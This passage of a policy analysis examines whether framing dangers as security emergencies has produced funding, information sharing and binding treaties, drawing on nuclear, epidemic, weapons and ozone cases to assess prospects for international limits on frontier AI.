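Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted international inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons and did not have to open their own facilities to inspection. On disarmament, they promised only to negotiate in good faith. Governments had rejected inspection in 1946, when it would have applied to the great powers, but by 1968 the great powers were asking other countries to accept it.

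Fear played some part in this bargain. Mutual vulnerability is a shared danger, and Americans and Russians had both seen in Cuba how it could get out of hand. But neither government needed speeches to persuade it of the danger, because each could count the other's missiles. It had taken two decades and tens of thousands of warheads to reach that point.

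## Disease: what security status did for funding and for sharing

In the nuclear case the danger came from a rival government, so fear of the weapon was hard to separate from fear of the rival. Epidemics usually have no enemy behind them, so if emergency framing can raise money and persuade governments to share information, it should work best for disease. Since 2000 governments have used this framing for AIDS, Ebola, influenza and COVID-19.

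### AIDS at the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council deals with war and peace, and until January 2000 it had never discussed a health issue. That month the American ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, got it to meet on AIDS. Vice-President Al Gore told the members that the epidemic was killing teachers, health workers and officials, and that the resulting crises threatened political stability.

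In *The HIV/AIDS – National Security Nexus*, Feldbaum (2009) used interviews with the people involved to reconstruct how the American draft resolution changed. The draft first called AIDS a danger to the whole world, but China, France and Russia opposed the Council dealing with the disease at all. The Americans then tried calling it a threat to Africa, and African governments refused. The version that passed linked AIDS to peacekeepers, who answer to the Council and might spread or catch HIV. R. P. Eddy, who worked on the draft, joked that by the end it did little more than note that some people sometimes thought HIV might be an issue.

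In July 2000 the Council passed Resolution 1308, whose central claim was that the pandemic "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" (quoted in *Exceptional epidemics*). Its practical parts cover only peacekeepers, for whom the Council recommended training and voluntary testing. Eddy later conceded that the link to peacekeepers was "overblown", because very few had caught HIV on missions. The wider claim about stability was also doubtful. Malawi's ambassador pointed out at the time that the worst-affected countries, including his own, had been free of conflict for a decade or more. Colin McInnes, a scholar of health and security, concluded in *HIV/AIDS and security* (2006) that the Council's case had been "somewhat speculative".

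The resolution did very little to get governments to share information. The United Nations could not make countries test the soldiers they lent it. Many did so anyway, but as of 2005 none had shared the results. Feldbaum also lists the classification of public health data as a hazard of linking AIDS to national security.

### Where the AIDS money came from

The funding record gives more support to those who favor treating a problem as a security emergency. International funding to fight AIDS ran at $300–400 million a year between 1996 and 1999, then rose steeply. American spending alone went from about $300 million in 1999 to over $1 billion in 2002 and $2.5 billion in 2005. Feldbaum treats the security framing as one significant cause among several.

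But the rise in AIDS funding had other substantial causes. According to *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*, the UN's AIDS programme published its first comprehensive figures on the epidemic in 1998, and aid for all purposes grew from $53.6 billion in 2000 to $61.1 billion in 2003. The price of a year's treatment fell from $12,000 to under $300. Activists were demanding that poor countries get the drugs that had turned AIDS into a chronic illness in rich ones. Britain's AIDS aid also climbed from 2000, although its government never treated the disease as a threat to British security. The Security Council's attention may still have influenced British ministers, so Britain is an imperfect comparison.

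The largest sum came from the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush announced in January 2003. The plan was to provide $15 billion over five years, almost $10 billion of it new, with a focus on fourteen countries in Africa and the Caribbean, according to the White House description archived by the American Presidency Project. When Bush signed the law that May, he called it "an emergency effort" (Burchfield 2003, *Bush Signs Bill Authorizing $15 Billion to Combat HIV/AIDS*). The law also covered tuberculosis and malaria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)*.

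Scholars disagree about whether security language produced this. Andrews writes in *PEPFAR* that the programme "emerged from the securitization of health", and lists the attacks of September 2001, the anthrax letters and the SARS outbreak of April 2003 among the catalysts. SARS cannot have prompted the programme, which Bush had announced three months earlier, but the outbreak may have helped the bill pass Congress.

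Feldbaum started with a similar expectation but dropped it after interviewing officials. Nazanin Samari-Kermani, who helped to design PEPFAR, said that national security was "hardly mentioned at all". The group that planned it in secret had asked whether the drugs were affordable and whether large-scale treatment in Africa would work. Bush called the plan "a work of mercy". American intelligence had recently named five strategically important countries where AIDS was about to spread, and PEPFAR's list included Nigeria and Ethiopia but not Russia, India or China. Several of Feldbaum's interviewees saw the plan as a way to soften America's image before the invasion of Iraq, and Feldbaum names pressure from evangelical Christians as another major motive. An interim assessment published by the Carnegie Council likewise found that political calculation at home and abroad shaped the programme more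 than pure humanitarian concern did.

Officials have reasons to describe their motives as generous, so the interviews are not conclusive. The choice of countries is stronger evidence, because a programme that followed the security argument would have spent heavily in Russia, India and China. Feldbaum concludes that AIDS would probably not have become a top government priority without the security argument, but that a humanitarian argument then released the money. That is plausible, but we cannot know what would have happened without Holbrooke's meeting in 2000. McInnes and Simon Rushton reviewed the evidence in *HIV, AIDS and security* (2010) and also found that the effects of securitizing AIDS were not straightforward and varied from case to case.

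Stefan Elbe warned in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006) that security language could raise money and still do harm. It could put soldiers and intelligence agencies, which can override patients' civil liberties, in charge of the response, and let governments treat their elites and armed forces first. In 2001 the US Defense Department began helping nine African militaries prevent HIV, mainly because it feared that AIDS would weaken armies and cause states to collapse. By 2005 it was working in 71 countries, but the programme was far smaller than PEPFAR. Security arguments therefore steered only a small part of the money towards soldiers, as Elbe had feared they would.

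### Ebola in 2014

The Security Council passed a much stronger resolution on Ebola. On 18 September 2014 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which declared the epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The Council had never described a disease outbreak that way. About 130 countries sponsored the resolution, and the next day the UN set up its first emergency health mission.

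By then Ebola had infected more than 5,300 people and killed about half of them. Health authorities had identified the outbreak in March, and the aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières had called it out of control in June. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare an international emergency until August. According to documents that the Associated Press obtained, WHO officials had hesitated in June partly because the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act.

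The Security Council's resolution was not the first alarm over Ebola and probably not the one that moved Congress, so looking only at what followed it gives it too much credit. The presidents of the affected countries had written to the UN for help in late August. At the start of September, Médecins Sans Frontières, which normally keeps its distance from armies, asked for military biohazard teams. President Obama announced on 16 September, two days before the Council's vote, that he was sending about 3,000 troops to Liberia. He asked Congress for emergency funds in November, after a traveller from Liberia had died of Ebola in Dallas and two of his nurses had caught it. Congress approved about $5.4 billion in December, more than half of it for work abroad.

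The emergency response was large, but it came late. American forces built eleven treatment units in Liberia, where infections were already falling by the time the units opened. *The New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the units had treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and that nine of them had treated none. Soldiers did speed up supplies and laboratory testing, and the money helped to end an epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. But a smaller sum spent in June 2014 would probably have done more.

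The Council also asked governments to lift their travel restrictions on the region, which were making it harder to bring in health workers. Canada and Australia stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries the following month. When a government treats a disease as a threat to its nation, the obvious response is to shut it out, and that gives the next country with an outbreak a reason not to report it.

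### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Sharing is a harder test of cooperation than funding, because a government can pay for safety without revealing anything. For decades national laboratories had sent influenza samples free of charge to a network run by the WHO. Its reference laboratories tracked how the virus was changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers.

Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half the people known to have caught it and more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without her country's permission. Rich governments had already ordered most of the vaccine that manufacturers could make in a pandemic, so Indonesians were unlikely to get a vaccine made from their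 own country's samples. Supari claimed sovereignty over viruses found on Indonesian territory. She later gave a security reason as well, writing that the United States might turn the samples into weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids this but provides no inspectors to check.

Governments took until May 2011 to settle the dispute. Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. The framework is not a treaty, but companies that receive the samples sign binding contracts. A large vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as giving the WHO at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is made, or reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. Manufacturers that use the network also pay it a combined $28 million a year.

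Indonesia's refusal looks mainly like a dispute over unequal benefits, since the settlement dealt with vaccines and money and barely addressed weapons. Elbe, writing in 2010, still thought security framing had helped cause it. Governments that saw H5N1 as a security threat rushed to stockpile scarce drugs and vaccines, and poorer countries could see that they would be last in line. His argument is persuasive within limits. The shortage of factories existed before anyone raised an alarm, but the alarm made governments compete for the limited supply.

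The alarm also gave Indonesia something to bargain with, because countries would not have spent four years negotiating over a virus they didn't fear. In this case, treating the virus as an emergency made sharing worse for several years, but may then have led to better terms for it.

### A vaccination campaign as cover

In 2011 the Central Intelligence Agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It hoped to obtain DNA from Osama bin Laden's family and confirm that he was living in a compound there. The *Guardian* exposed the scheme that July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. Taliban propaganda then presented vaccination as a foreign plot. A Taliban commander banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan in 2012, and gunmen began killing vaccinators.

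To measure the damage, the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared children old enough to have been vaccinated before the news broke with younger children. They also compared districts where Islamist parties had many voters with districts where they had few. After the disclosure, vaccination rates in the districts with stronger Islamist support fell by 23–39% relative to the others. The comparison between districts makes this convincing, because a national problem such as a vaccine shortage would not produce that pattern. However, it cannot separate the effect of the ruse itself from the effect of how the Taliban used it.

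In this case, a security agency used the access that people give to health workers. Nobody had treated hepatitis B as a security emergency, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of calling a disease one. The White House promised in 2014 that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. The same risk would arise with any foreign inspector whom a government suspected of also working for an intelligence service.

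### COVID-19

The Chinese scientist Zhang Yongzhen and his team put the COVID-19 virus's genome online in early January 2020 without waiting for official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. A pharmaceutical industry representative quoted in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) credits early access to the genome with helping companies to develop vaccines so quickly.

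Scientists sent by the WHO visited Wuhan in early 2021 to investigate the origin of COVID-19, but China refused them the raw data on the earliest known patients. That July it rejected a second phase of the inquiry, which would have included audits of Wuhan laboratories. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on origins reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or details of the laboratories' work and safety. Without this information, the group could not rule out either an animal source or a laboratory accident.

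Hostile framing from abroad probably contributed to China's secrecy. President Trump was calling COVID-19 the "Chinese virus" by March 2020. In April the Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving WHO investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors, and China soon put heavy tariffs on Australian barley. Chinese officials had some reason to expect that an inquiry would be used to blame them. But they had already told laboratories at the beginning of January not to publish findings without approval, weeks before foreign politicians were paying much attention. Blame from abroad can explain at most why they became less open later.

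In 2014 the Security Council acted on Ebola within three weeks of the West African presidents' appeal. In 2020 it took until 1 July to pass its first resolution on COVID-19, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the WHO. Many leaders were calling the pandemic a war, and the alarm was much greater than it had been over Ebola. But rivalry between the United States and China had also become much worse, and this seems to explain the delay better than the greater alarm does. Another reason is that the countries where Ebola broke out wanted foreign help, while China feared blame.

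Emergency framing brought in money. Trump described himself as a wartime president, and his administration put a general in charge of logistics for Operation Warp Speed, which committed more than $10 billion to vaccines within months. Companies had effective vaccines before the end of 2020, but distribution was unequal. Canada had ordered enough doses to vaccinate its population several times over. On 18 January 2021, the head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had given 25 doses. India, the main supplier to the international scheme for poorer countries, held back exports that spring when its own cases soared.

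It is doubtful that security framing caused the hoarding. Rich countries also bought up most of the influenza vaccine in 2009, and governments that answer to voters tend to serve them first whatever language they use. Calling the pandemic a war did make the hoarding easier to justify. By the measure used for AI, spending on Warp Speed counts partly as cooperation, because the vaccines eventually protected people in many countries, and partly as a national programme whose benefits reached other countries late.

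### The Pandemic Agreement

More than two dozen leaders called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, at the height of the alarm. WHO members were able to adopt the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 only because they had put off the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) reports that countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and that they missed the original May 2026 deadline for doing so.

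The annex reopens Indonesia's argument, this time over every dangerous pathogen. Under the agreement, participating companies would aim to make 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce in a pandemic available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. According to KBIA, wealthier countries want governments to quickly upload genetic data to a database that scientists can easily use. Many poorer countries want users to register and sign contracts first, because they expect to lose their leverage once the data is public. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute says these countries have "very bitter memories" of COVID-19 and want guarantees that whoever shares a sample today will get the resulting vaccine tomorrow.

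Progress has been slow. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reports that negotiators in September 2026 were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. After two more weeks of talks in November, negotiators reported significant progress on a legally binding system for sharing benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They have three more sessions before the World Health Assembly meets in May 2027, now the target date according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, home to several of the largest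 vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026.

WHO Director-General Tedros has been telling delegates that the real deadline is the next pandemic. They have heard such warnings for five years and mostly accept them. They disagree about what countries should get in return for sharing virus samples, and more alarm would not settle that. Governments without frontier AI companies may likewise ask what they would get in return for reporting AI incidents or opening their data centres to inspectors, since the systems their reports made safer would belong to others.

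## Whether binding agreements need an emergency

Some people say that governments will limit frontier AI only after an emergency. If an emergency is necessary, every existing binding limit must have followed one. Listing treaties that followed a crisis cannot prove this, because one clear case of a treaty without a crisis would refute it. A fair counterexample is a treaty that legally obliges its parties not to do something, includes rivals, and was agreed without a widely accepted claim that a nation or humanity was in mortal danger.

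The nuclear treaties of the 1960s are a poor test of whether binding agreements need an emergency, because they followed soon after the Cuban missile crisis. Four treaties on other subjects are better tests.

| Treaty | Did anyone invoke survival, and whose? | Binding limit | Inspection | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No | No military bases, weapons tests or nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Yes, anywhere and at any time | Little at stake, frozen territorial claims, existing scientific cooperation |
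| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly: President Nixon spoke of dangers to mankind | No developing, making or stockpiling of biological weapons | None | Nixon saw little military use for them |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Rarely: most warnings were about health and the environment | Scheduled cuts in chemicals that destroy ozone | No routine inspection; countries report their own figures | Science, substitutes, trade measures |
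| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Rarely: most people objected to the weapons' cruelty | No making, keeping or using of chemical weapons | Yes, including commercial plants | End of the Cold War, support from industry |

Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of Kurds with poison gas at Halabja, and the pictures horrified people abroad, though few feared for their own country's survival. Improving relations between Washington and Moscow probably mattered more. In 1990 the two governments, which held most of the world's chemical weapons, agreed to destroy the bulk of them. Chemical companies helped work out inspection rules they could accept. American manufacturers later pressed the Senate to ratify, partly because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

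### A treaty without an emergency

The Antarctic Treaty is the clearest counterexample to the idea that binding agreements need an emergency. According to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, its twelve signatories were the countries whose scientists had been active in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were then in a nuclear arms race. Under the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), each of the twelve may appoint its own citizens as observers, with "complete freedom of access at any time" to all of Antarctica, including other countries' stations. The Soviet Union accepted American observers at its Antarctic bases even though its diplomats were disputing on-site inspection in the test-ban talks at the time.

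The Antarctic Treaty's preamble appeals to "the interest of all mankind" in keeping Antarctica peaceful and open to science, and it names no threat to anyone's existence. Governments did have security worries. Argentina, Britain and Chile claimed overlapping territory, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party. The signatories froze the dispute. No country gave up its claim or recognized anyone else's, and none could make a new one while the treaty was in force.

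So the claim that treaties require an emergency is false as stated. A defender can reply that Antarctica was easy because nobody had much to lose, and that governments need an emergency to give up something valuable. That claim is more reasonable, and the agreements on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals are better tests of it.

### Renouncing germ weapons

The United States had run a biological weapons programme since the Second World War, and its military doctrine treated the stockpile as a deterrent. When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, nobody had reviewed the policy comprehensively for more than fifteen years, and members of Congress were pressing for a review. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah after a nearby Army test of nerve gas, and in July 1969 a nerve gas leak on the Japanese island of Okinawa made American servicemen ill. *US Policy on Chemical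 and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a government paper from that November, attributes the controversy to incidents in testing, transport, disposal and storage, and to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The public was angry about chemical weapons and accidents, and that anger had little to do with human extinction.

On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons. He warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics and harm to future generations. He added that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", as quoted in the columnist Jonathan Power's *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* (2003). This is the language of humanity securitization, but officials had spent six months preparing the decision. Power writes that Nixon privately saw little military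 use for the weapons and was offering "a sop to public opinion" during the Vietnam protests. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Because it had those weapons, the United States gave up little by renouncing biological ones. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) also attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

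The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to the two programmes separately. Splitting them let Nixon give up biological weapons, which he valued least, while the armed forces kept chemical weapons for retaliation. Britain had already proposed that the disarmament talks in Geneva deal with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. According to the U.S. State Department's history, Nixon's announcement was meant to prepare for Senate ratification of the convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons. The Senate ratified neither during his first term.

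Sears read this history as a case in which the great powers agreed that humanity faced an existential threat and acted on it. His three conditions fit quite well. The nuclear balance was fairly stable, few American generals fought for the weapons, and the president thought them dangerous and useless. But in *Nathan Sears*, a posthumous tribute, Haydn Belfield (2023) questions whether the convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

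Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, said his superiors assumed the Americans were cheating too. American restraint was genuine, but it did not reassure Moscow because the convention had no inspectors and gave neither side a good way to check on the other. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, but the United States and the Soviet Union each held a veto there.

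The convention is a poor counterexample to the narrower claim about valuable technologies. Alarm about a threat to humanity may have helped produce it, as Sears argues, but if Power is right, the United States gave up weapons it hardly wanted, and the government that did want them kept making them.

### The verification protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention had no system for checking compliance, so from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol under which governments would declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's draft. American officials argued that visits would not catch violations, since a small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria and quickly remove them, and that inspectors might learn the secrets of drug companies and of the country's own biological defence work. Several allies thought an imperfect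 protocol was better than none.

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. If fear makes governments accept inspection, it should have done so then. Instead, at a review conference for the Biological Weapons Convention a few weeks later, the American delegation proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating an inspection protocol. In December the conference suspended its work for a year, and governments have still not agreed on a protocol. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Global Threats of Biological Weapons and the West's Vulnerability* (2025) cites two reasons why the world is badly placed to detect such weapons: there is no meaningful enforcement, and there is no counterpart to the international agency that inspects nuclear plants.

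The episode does not show that alarm never helps inspection. The Bush administration had turned against the protocol before the letters, and it distrusted arms treaties in general. Terrorists had also just attacked New York and Washington, and a protocol between governments would have done little about terrorism. But the American objections would still have applied amid alarm, because a government that fears germ warfare has more reason to keep its defences secret.

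### Whether the ozone hole was an emergency

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were valuable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required no concrete action, according to Ritchie and Roser's *International Environmental Treaties Data Introduction*.

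Two months later, three British scientists reported that the springtime ozone layer above their Antarctic station had thinned by about 40%. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Because the discovery came between the two agreements, it looks like the cause of the second.

There are good reasons to doubt that the ozone hole was the main cause of the Montreal Protocol. Delegates in Vienna had called for a protocol on CFCs, by 1987 if possible, before anyone published news of the hole. During the negotiations, scientists disagreed about what had caused it, and some suspected winds or solar activity. Aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica when delegates met in Montreal, and researchers announced their first results two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the talks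 had left the hole aside because its cause was unsettled. But his account makes diplomats like him look careful, and every delegate knew about the hole. The political scientist Karen Litfin thinks it made them more willing to act before they were sure.

Even so, few people argued in 1987 that anyone's survival was at stake. The debate was mostly about skin cancer, cataracts and crops, and a member of President Reagan's cabinet reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes policymakers as "facing an existential risk". That is a defensible judgement of the danger, since later modelling suggests that uncontrolled CFCs would have destroyed about two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065. But securitization depends on what people claimed and accepted at the time. The ozone hole caused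 alarm, but governments in the 1980s responded with scientific panels, cost estimates and gradual cuts, which is ordinary politics and hardly an emergency in the sense of securitization theory.

Alarm had more effect after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer over the northern hemisphere too, and in 1990 governments agreed to tighten the treaty and phase out CFCs completely.

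### Science, substitutes and trade

The American government had unusually strong reasons to sign the Montreal Protocol. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the United States, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, would exceed the costs more than a hundredfold. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded its costs. It could therefore act without first trusting its rivals, but a government that fears losing an AI race needs that trust before it acts.

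Companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to do so when it came out in favour of international limits in 1986. IGSD also credits scientists, consumer boycotts and technical innovation. The protocol's members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government that refused to join would lose its suppliers or customers and gain little.

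The Montreal Protocol's design also helped. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes three expert panels, on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics, whose findings let members adjust the controls. The treaty also treats countries that need help separately from those with the money and technology to act. Every country now belongs, and according to the International Science Council, members have phased out 99% of the substances it controls.

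The Montreal Protocol counts against even the narrower claim, because governments limited a valuable commercial product without first accepting that survival was at stake. But substitutes were already in sight. None of these treaties required a great power to give up a technology that it expected would decide who dominated the world. Baruch's plan for atomic energy did, and it failed despite an emergency.

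### Emergencies without limits

Those four treaties cannot show how much alarm helps, because a list of successful negotiations leaves out the cases where alarm failed. Climate change is the largest of these. The Security Council first debated it as a security threat in 2007, yet the 2015 Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the American withdrawal took effect in January 2026. McKenzie's *The Ultimate Collective Problem: Why National Security Can't Solve Global Climate Change* asks whether treating the climate as a security issue could overcome the energy industry's power to block laws, and answers that it could not.

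Emergency framing is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding limit, but it could still make one more likely. Testing this would require comparing negotiations prompted by an emergency with similar ones that were not, including negotiations that failed. No study has done this on a large scale.

### Which treaties work

Researchers do have broader evidence about what happens after governments sign. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed the quantitative research on treaties in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies, of which 82 reported enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically. These covered 53 treaties. (*Lessons for COP30* describes this as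 an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties in existence.)

Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. In other fields, Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect on average, and sometimes harm. For example, countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them. The Soviet Union could expect similar credit from the Biological Weapons Convention, with as little risk.

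The team then compared four ways of making governments comply: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement, which means penalties such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier adds that smaller negotiations did better, especially those with fewer than about five countries, perhaps because those governments already thought alike. Effects were also largest when measured around the time of signing. He thinks the attention surrounding a negotiation may matter more than the law that follows. This gives advocates of alarm some support, since alarm attracts attention, but an effect that fades after signing would do little to limit a technology over decades.

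The result on oversight seems to weaken the case for limiting AI through inspections, but it may mean only that inspections achieve little when nobody punishes the violations they find. Arms control may also differ from the other fields. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade, in which each country keeps its promises in exchange for the other's, with disarmament, in which every country needs to know whether any other is cheating. This is why disarmament treaties rely on independent inspection.

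Governments also choose which treaties to join, so a correlation between a feature and good results may not mean that the feature produced them. An analysis published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. Some countries that joined never wanted the bomb, while the treaty may have restrained others, and nobody can tell for certain which were which. Averages can also hide exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, which worked even though environmental treaties showed no effect overall. Its trade penalties are the kind of enforcement supported by the synthesis.

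### A fast-moving commercial technology

Three of the Montreal Protocol's advantages are missing for AI. No safer product is ready to replace frontier models, although a limit on self-improving systems would still let companies sell the models they have. A country that slows down alone may lose ground, whereas one that cut CFCs alone was still better off. Cheating on CFCs can also be detected in the air, but secretly training a model leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

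Other features of the Montreal Protocol would transfer better to AI. Its members can tighten existing controls by vote, without every parliament ratifying the change, which would suit a technology whose dangers change within months. Trade penalties could work through advanced chips, since only a few countries make the chips and the machines that produce them. But the United States already keeps its best chips from China because of their rivalry, so threatening a ban would put less pressure on China, whose agreement matters most. Offering to lift the existing controls might be more persuasive.

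The weapons conventions define their bans by purpose, which leaves room for legitimate uses. E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons* quotes the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention's definition, which covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. A pathogen designed with AI would fall under it without amendment. Even so, NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that new technology is outpacing the convention, and proposes extending it to cyber-biological threats and attacks on infrastructure. A ban defined by purpose would be harder to apply to AI, because a general-purpose model trained to teach chemistry may also help someone make nerve agents.

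Makers of synthetic DNA are a closer parallel to AI companies than chemical companies are. They sell a fast-changing product worldwide, and a customer could use it to build a pathogen. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls treaties the strongest tool for governing them, because a seller in an unregulated country can undo everyone else's precautions. In principle, governments would only have to clarify that existing law, including the Biological Weapons Convention, requires sellers to screen their orders, but the paper predicts that consensus will be difficult in the present political climate. The Council of Europe's AI convention shows that governments can conclude a treaty on AI through ordinary politics, but it does not limit how powerful AI systems may be.

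The best remaining argument for emergency framing is that there may be little time to reach an agreement. The Antarctic Treaty took about a year and a half from President Eisenhower's invitation to the signing, and the signatories gave up little. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Christiano fears an AI takeover within three years, and if he is right, a treaty that took as long as Montreal would come too late. An emergency might speed up the process, but the quick treaties followed long preparation. The final talks on the 1963 test ban were short, but the governments had been discussing a ban for almost five years.

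## What AI alarms have produced between governments since 2023

In the three and a half years since the extinction statement of May 2023, governments have held summits on AI and founded institutes to test it, and the United States and China have opened talks. Governments have also spent some money and tell each other a little more than before. They have agreed on no binding limit on frontier AI, and the United States and China have no way to check on each other.

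| Step | Binding limit | Money for shared safety | Checks between states | Exchange of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | None | Britain and the United States set up testing institutes | None | A joint scientific report |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | None; 16 companies make pledges | Small British research grants | None | Companies promise to publish safety plans |
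| Biden–Xi talks, 2023–2024 | None; a statement on nuclear decisions | None | None | One meeting on AI |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Legal duties, but no ban on building anything | None | Members report to one another | Members share relevant information |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | None | None | None | Little beyond the summit itself |
| Trump–Xi summit, September 2026 | None | None | None | One dialogue, and an incident channel agreed |
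| Trump–Xi meeting, November 2026 | None; a spoken understanding | None | None | A second dialogue planned |

### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement appeared. In a speech that October he quoted the statement, but said he did not want to be alarmist and that nobody needed to lose sleep over the danger yet. On 1 November, at Bletchley Park, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

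In the terms of securitization theory, both great powers accepted part of the claim that AI endangered everyone, but they accepted no exceptional measures in response. The signatories promised to keep meeting and to support a scientific report on AI risks, which Yoshua Bengio later led. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading companies that public institutes should test new models before release. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, argued in a London speech that everyday harms should also count as existential, such as an old man losing his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

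Alarm about AI explains the Bletchley summit better than accidents or trade do. No accident involving a frontier model prompted the summit, and no trade deal depended on it. Sunak had discussed threats to human existence with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. But he also wanted Britain to become the home of AI safety regulation, and a summit on a subject that no other government had taken the lead on was an easy way to pursue that.

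### Institutes and their budgets

In April 2023, before the extinction statement, the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Ministers presented it mainly as a way for Britain to develop its own capability and to use AI in public services. Alarm may have played some part, since a widely reported open letter had called a month earlier for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

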